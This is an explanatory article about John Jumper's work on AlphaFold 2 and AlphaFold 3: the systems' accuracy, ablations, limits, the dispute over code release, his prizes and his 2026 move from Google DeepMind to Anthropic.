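*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, an account by researchers who had supplied one of the proteins, gives AlphaFold 2's median GDT across all targets as 92.4. Even on the hardest targets AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the second-best predictions were below 60. During the assessment, the assessors knew the group only by a number, and one said it was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

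The researchers had X-ray data for a protein of their own, T1100, a receptor from a single-celled organism, but had failed for years to work out its structure from the data. AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough to let them do so. This helped to settle the matter, because nobody could have leaked a structure that hadn't been solved yet.

AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative among the training structures and found a median backbone error of 1.46 ångströms. The error was higher than in the contest partly because they scored whole chains, which included any mistakes in how domains fit together.

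### What the ablations found

AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 GDT points higher than AlphaFold 1 on difficult targets. To find out why, the team removed parts of the system, retrained it and measured how much accuracy dropped.

Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that removing the structure module's special attention lowered AlphaFold's score by 2 to 2.5 points. Many outsiders had credited this attention for the system's success, because networks that respect rotation were a popular research topic. Giving the network ready-made correlations between positions instead of the full alignment lowered the score by one or two points. Almost all the losses were small, but when the team removed both the special attention and recycling, the score fell by perhaps 12 to 15 points, far more than he would have expected from the separate results. He attributes this to the team having solved most problems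 in two ways, so the system could still work well without one of them.

Those numbers are from memory, but the 2021 paper shows the same pattern in the input data. AlphaFold 2 draws on two large collections that include sequences from microbes in soil, seawater and other environments. Leaving out either one lowered the score by less than a point (0.4 and 0.7), but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins were barely affected, while a few lost more than 20 points because they had hardly any related sequences elsewhere.

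A small loss in an ablation therefore doesn't prove that a part is unimportant, and the separate losses can't be added up to explain the 30 points. On one slide of his Nobel lecture, Jumper asked which parts mattered and answered "All of it".

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, and his laboratory provided better evidence that the design mattered. They retrained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the structures in the Protein Data Bank, and it was still more accurate than AlphaFold 1. Jumper concludes that the new design was worth about 100 times as much data, though this applies only to experimental structures. AlphaFold 2 still needed related sequences, and its accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 of them.

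The team also looked at the network's intermediate predictions by training a separate structure module for each Evoformer block. For one bacterial protein, the network found the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the helices and sheets almost until the end. Jumper says most of the network's capacity goes into geometry and that evolution matters mainly in the first few layers.

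### 200 million structures

In July 2021 DeepMind published the paper and the code, along with a free database that it had built with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database began with about 350,000 predictions, including nearly every human protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had until then covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. A year later the database grew to over 200 million predictions, close to one for every protein sequence known at the time.

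Experts had already been trying the code for about a week, but Jumper says other biologists doubted that it would work on proteins as hard as theirs. After they looked those proteins up, he recalls in Google DeepMind's podcast *AlphaFold* (2025), someone asked on Twitter how DeepMind had got hold of their unpublished structure.

Researchers also ran the program themselves, often for things its developers hadn't planned. Two groups wanted to know which protein on a human sperm cell attaches to the egg. The 2,000 or so candidates were far too many to test in the laboratory, so they used AlphaFold to predict which would bind to the known egg proteins. Both groups identified the same protein. When they removed or altered it, sperm still reached the egg but didn't fertilise it.

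### What AlphaFold leaves out

CASP's organisers declared structure prediction "largely solved for single proteins", but AlphaFold 2 doesn't show how a chain folds. Its intermediate predictions aren't a folding path, since some of them are shapes that no real protein could take.

AlphaFold also doesn't provide a theory that a person could apply without the program, as Jumper accepts. He distinguishes between predicting a result, controlling it and understanding it, and says that understanding means having a set of facts small enough to fit on an index card and pass on to someone else. AlphaFold makes predictions, but in his words, we "have to derive our own understanding", partly by studying the 200 million structures it has predicted.

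AlphaFold seems to have learned more than a catalogue of known shapes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a protein has vastly more possible shapes than the Protein Data Bank has examples, and suggests that the network has in effect learned an energy surface, on which stable shapes sit lowest. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* supports this. The study gave AlphaFold up to 150 candidate structures for each CASP14 protein, without related sequences, and used its confidence scores to pick the best. This worked better than every method entered in the contest for that task. The network can apparently recognise a good structure without related sequences, although it usually needs them to find one. But such an energy surface would explain only which shape is stable, not how the protein reaches it.

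A bigger gap for biologists is motion. AlphaFold 2 normally predicts one shape for a protein, whereas Anton's millisecond simulation showed the protein BPTI switching between several. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compares AlphaFold 2's predictions with nuclear magnetic resonance data from CASP14. For two proteins, the predictions fitted the data at least as well as the experimenters' own structures. For a third, which was very flexible, the prediction fitted less well.

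In the 2025 podcast, Jumper said another limit is that AlphaFold isn't sensitive to changes in a single amino acid. Such a change can cause disease by making a protein unstable, but AlphaFold may still predict much the same structure. AlphaFold 2 is also weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on the other proteins around them.

AlphaFold rests on other people's experiments. In *Starting at Go*, an essay on a prize that Jumper and Hassabis won, Rothman (2023) says that their achievement built on decades of structural biology. Jumper agrees, and in 2026 he described AlphaFold as a predictor of what one particular experiment will show, not "a model of the entire cell". He estimates that it has made structural biology as a whole perhaps 10% faster. AlphaFold can replace a year's work with a few minutes of computing, but the overall gain is modest because predictions still need checking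 and knowing a structure is only one step in finding out what a protein does.

Many of the archive's structures show a protein attached to DNA, RNA or a drug, but the team had discarded those other molecules because AlphaFold 2 could handle only amino acids. Even before the 2020 results were public, Jumper and his colleagues were talking about a version that would predict everything in the archive.

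## Later work, honours and the move to Anthropic

Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company it had spun out in 2021 under Hassabis. The paper on AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Jumper is the last of its 48 authors, a place biologists usually give to whoever directed the research.

### AlphaFold 3

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. A user types in the sequences and, for a drug, a line of text that encodes its atoms and bonds. In one example, the system predicted the structure of a 7,663-unit part of the human ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins from amino acids and is itself made of protein and RNA. The prediction scored 86.9 on GDT,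 a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a predicted structure matches the experimental one.

AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry made it hard to extend to drugs and other molecules. It represented each amino acid as a rigid triangle with side-chain rotation angles, which works because all amino acids share the same backbone. Drugs don't have that backbone, so the programmers would have needed special rules for many kinds of molecules. AlphaFold 2 also needed carefully tuned penalties in training to stop it producing chemically impossible structures.

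The team had already found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module made only a modest difference to its accuracy. For AlphaFold 3 they replaced the module with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It works directly on the positions of atoms. In training, the program takes a measured structure with atom positions $x$ and adds random noise:

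$$x_{\text{noisy}} = x + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a set of random numbers with a typical size of 1, and $\sigma$ sets how far the atoms move. The network is given the noisy positions and has to recover the true ones. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 ångströms, every atom is almost in place and the network only has to correct small errors in the bonds. If $\sigma$ is 50 ångströms, almost nothing of the shape remains, and the network has to predict the overall arrangement from the earlier layers' information about the molecules. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise a little at a time.

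The network learns correct bond geometry from the low-noise examples, so it no longer needs the rotation angles or the penalties. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it also has no special treatment of rotation. It is trained on structures in random orientations and has to learn that orientation doesn't matter. This supports Jumper's view that outsiders gave that feature of AlphaFold 2 too much credit.

*How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology*, an independent review, comments that the new structure module "does away with almost everything that was believed to make AlphaFold2 successful". That is fair for the module, but AlphaFold 3 kept much of the rest of the network. It still has 48 blocks that revise a table of pairs in largely the same way as before. Only four simpler blocks now process the multiple sequence alignment, and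 they pass their results to the pair table. Despite the alignment's smaller role, AlphaFold 3 is still less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

Diffusion introduced a new problem because it gives each prediction neat local geometry even where the overall arrangement of the parts is uncertain, so a wrong structure can look convincing. In particular, AlphaFold 3 tended to produce false compact structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The team added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, to the training data. Those predictions usually show shapeless stretches as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same, which greatly reduced the problem.

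Estimating confidence also became harder. AlphaFold 2 had learned to predict its own errors by comparing finished structures with the real ones during training, but a diffusion model trains on only one noise-removal step at a time. The team therefore added quick full predictions to the training, made with larger steps, so that the network could learn to estimate their errors.

AlphaFold 3 beat specialised programs by a substantial margin in all but one of the categories the team tested. The test for drugs and other small molecules used 428 structures released since 2021 and counted a prediction as correct if the molecule was within 2 ångströms of its measured position. For this test, the team trained a separate copy of AlphaFold 3 on structures from before October 2019, so that the test structures weren't in its training data. This copy did much better than traditional docking programs, which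 fit a molecule into a known protein structure. The docking programs had an unfair advantage because they received information from the solved structure that a researcher with a new drug wouldn't have.

AlphaFold 3's results for RNA and antibodies were less clear-cut. On ten RNA targets from the 2022 CASP contest, it did better on average than the best AI-based entry but worse than the best entry that had help from human experts. It was markedly better than AlphaFold-Multimer on antibodies, but that result came from choosing the most confident of 5,000 predictions for each complex, rather than the usual 25.

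### The dispute over the code

DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code with its paper. For AlphaFold 3, it offered only pseudocode, a written outline of the program's steps that a computer can't run, and a free website for non-commercial use. In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said researchers were emailing each other within an hour of publication. "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them," she said of the paper's claims.

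Researchers sent *Nature* a protest letter on 14 May, and more than 1,000 scientists signed it. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who helped write it, had reviewed the paper for the journal. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), the letter says he didn't get access to the code during review "despite repeated requests". The signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but argued that a journal paper should let other scientists reproduce the results and build on them. They said this one contained about as much detail as an announcement on a company website.

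DeepMind's stated reason for offering AlphaFold 3 only through a website was that this struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of a *Nature* news story. Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to cite biosecurity and ethical concerns instead, according to ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*.

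DeepMind soon promised to release the code within half a year, and did so on 11 November 2024, as Tom (2024) told a University of California, San Francisco mailing list the same day. Anyone could now download the code for non-commercial use. Only academic scientists could get the trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, and they had to apply to DeepMind first. Academics could therefore check the claims after six months, but drug companies still couldn't run DeepMind's version themselves.

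Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* mentions reports that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free and widely available caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Independent groups have since developed their own versions of AlphaFold 3.

### The prizes, and who did what

In 2023, Jumper and Hassabis shared the Breakthrough Prize in Life Sciences for a deep-learning method that predicts protein structures quickly and accurately from their sequences. That year they also shared the Canada Gairdner International Award and the Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award, both for AlphaFold.

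In October 2024, Jumper and Hassabis shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction", so each received a quarter. Their half was for AlphaFold 2, as AlphaFold 3 had come out only five months earlier. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for computational protein design, which means devising new proteins. At 39, Jumper was the youngest chemistry laureate in more than 70 years.

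*Nature* named Jumper one of its ten people who mattered in science in 2021. His other honours include the Wiley Prize, the BBVA Foundation Frontiers of Knowledge Award and the Marshall Medal. He was elected to the Royal Society in 2025 and to the US National Academy of Engineering in 2026.

Jumper and Hassabis received equal shares of all four major prizes, although they had different jobs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says in its account of the Nobel Prize for general readers that DeepMind promoted Jumper when the first AlphaFold team was making little progress, and that he and Hassabis then led the redesign together. The Gairdner Foundation calls Jumper the research lead in its biography of him. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, an annual gathering of laureates and young scientists, say that he led the work on AlphaFold 2 "in addition to doing research himself".

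The AlphaFold 2 paper credits both Jumper and Hassabis with leading the research, but of the two, it lists only Jumper among the people who developed the network and its training. It lists Hassabis among those who managed the research and those who conceived the AlphaFold project. Jumper, Richard Evans and Andrew Senior conceived the end-to-end approach, in which one network predicts the structure from the sequence.

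Evans is therefore credited with original ideas for both the project and the approach, but neither he nor Senior, who had led the first AlphaFold team, shared any of these four prizes. The paper lists 34 authors, 19 of them as equal contributors, and Jumper himself has said that science needs teams. The Nobel committee could recognise at most two of the 34, because its rules allow no more than three winners per prize and Baker was one. The prizes are reasonable as awards for leading the project, but a poor guide to who invented which part of AlphaFold.

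### What he expects from AI in science

At a symposium for the 2024 laureates at the Swedish embassy in Washington, Jumper said he hoped people would come to see AlphaFold as one of the first AI systems to matter deeply to biology, "but just one of many". Chemistry World's *AlphaFold developer says AI is just getting started in science* reports that he expected the same in other sciences.

Jumper has cautioned that, unless general reasoning systems improve, AI may help only the fields that have good data. Protein structure was an unusually favourable case, with decades of measurements in one public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and a blind test to show whether a method worked. Even there, data can be scarce. Some of AlphaFold 3's abilities peaked early in training and then got worse, probably because the network was memorising the few examples it had, while others still needed more training.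 Many sciences have no comparable archive, so a specialised network like AlphaFold would have little to learn from.

A general system might get around this by drawing on what scientists have already written. Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune editor who has interviewed Jumper many times, writes that Jumper was intrigued by the idea of using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as tools for science. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Kahn (2026) says that after the Nobel Prize, Jumper also kept working on how proteins bind to one another and to drugs.

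Jumper has said little in public about the risks of AI or about how companies should release it.

### His last years at Google DeepMind

News reports called Jumper a director when he won the Nobel Prize. By June 2026, his LinkedIn page gave his title as "VP, Engineering Fellow".

Jumper's later work included AI coding tools. Outlook Business' *Google DeepMind loses Nobel winner John Jumper to Anthropic*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes him as a key member of the team developing them at Google. Former employees told Bloomberg that Google had struggled to sell such tools to businesses. It isn't clear what Jumper did on the team or for how long.

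The Financial Times reported in the summer of 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team and moved researchers to Isomorphic Labs and to other work, including Google's Gemini models, enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so the breakup began well before Jumper announced his departure.

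John Moult of CASP didn't find this surprising. He said DeepMind had picked a problem where it could show clearly whether it had succeeded, and "they did it. What's the next mission?" He also said researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how molecules will bind to them. AlphaFold 3 had improved binding predictions but hadn't solved the problem.

### The move to Anthropic

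Jumper announced on X on 19 June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic, and that he would first take some time to recharge. He thanked Hassabis for taking "a real chance" on him as leader of the AlphaFold team only six months after his doctorate. That would be late 2017 or early 2018. Senior was still leading the first AlphaFold team then, so Jumper presumably means the research that became AlphaFold 2.

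He also wrote that the whole Google DeepMind team had taught him "so much about how to do great science", according to excerpts in *AlphaFold team lead departs Google DeepMind after 9 years to join Anthropic*. He called the laboratory a "special place" and said he would still be excited to hear about its discoveries. Hassabis replied that AlphaFold had "changed the world". The company said it was grateful for his contributions and wished him well, Singh reported for Reuters in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

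Jumper gave no public reason for leaving. Kahn, who knows him better than most reporters do, guesses that he saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, as he didn't strike Kahn as someone motivated mainly by money. For *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) spoke to five current and former employees about why people in general were leaving. They mentioned low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, large offers from rivals, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Some researchers also felt that commercial work on Gemini was displacing open-ended science. These accounts don't establish why Jumper himself left.

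Jumper was one of many researchers leaving Google DeepMind. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had announced his move to OpenAI the day before Jumper's announcement, and two of Jumper's AlphaFold 2 co-authors, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where researchers work, found that a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. It also found that 13 of the 29 AlphaFold 2 authors it counted had left DeepMind, though the paper lists more than 29.

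Anthropic, best known for its Claude models, was already expanding into biology. In February it had announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (Goldman, 2026). In April it paid $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, most of them computational biologists formerly at the drug company Genentech. Constantin suggests that hiring Jumper fits these plans, but the partnerships and the acquisition came before he announced his move, and there is no evidence that he was involved in them.

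Anthropic confirmed in June that Jumper would be joining, but neither he nor the company said what he would do there. As of early December 2026, neither had publicly given a start date or job title, and his 19 June post remained the last confirmed statement of his plans.
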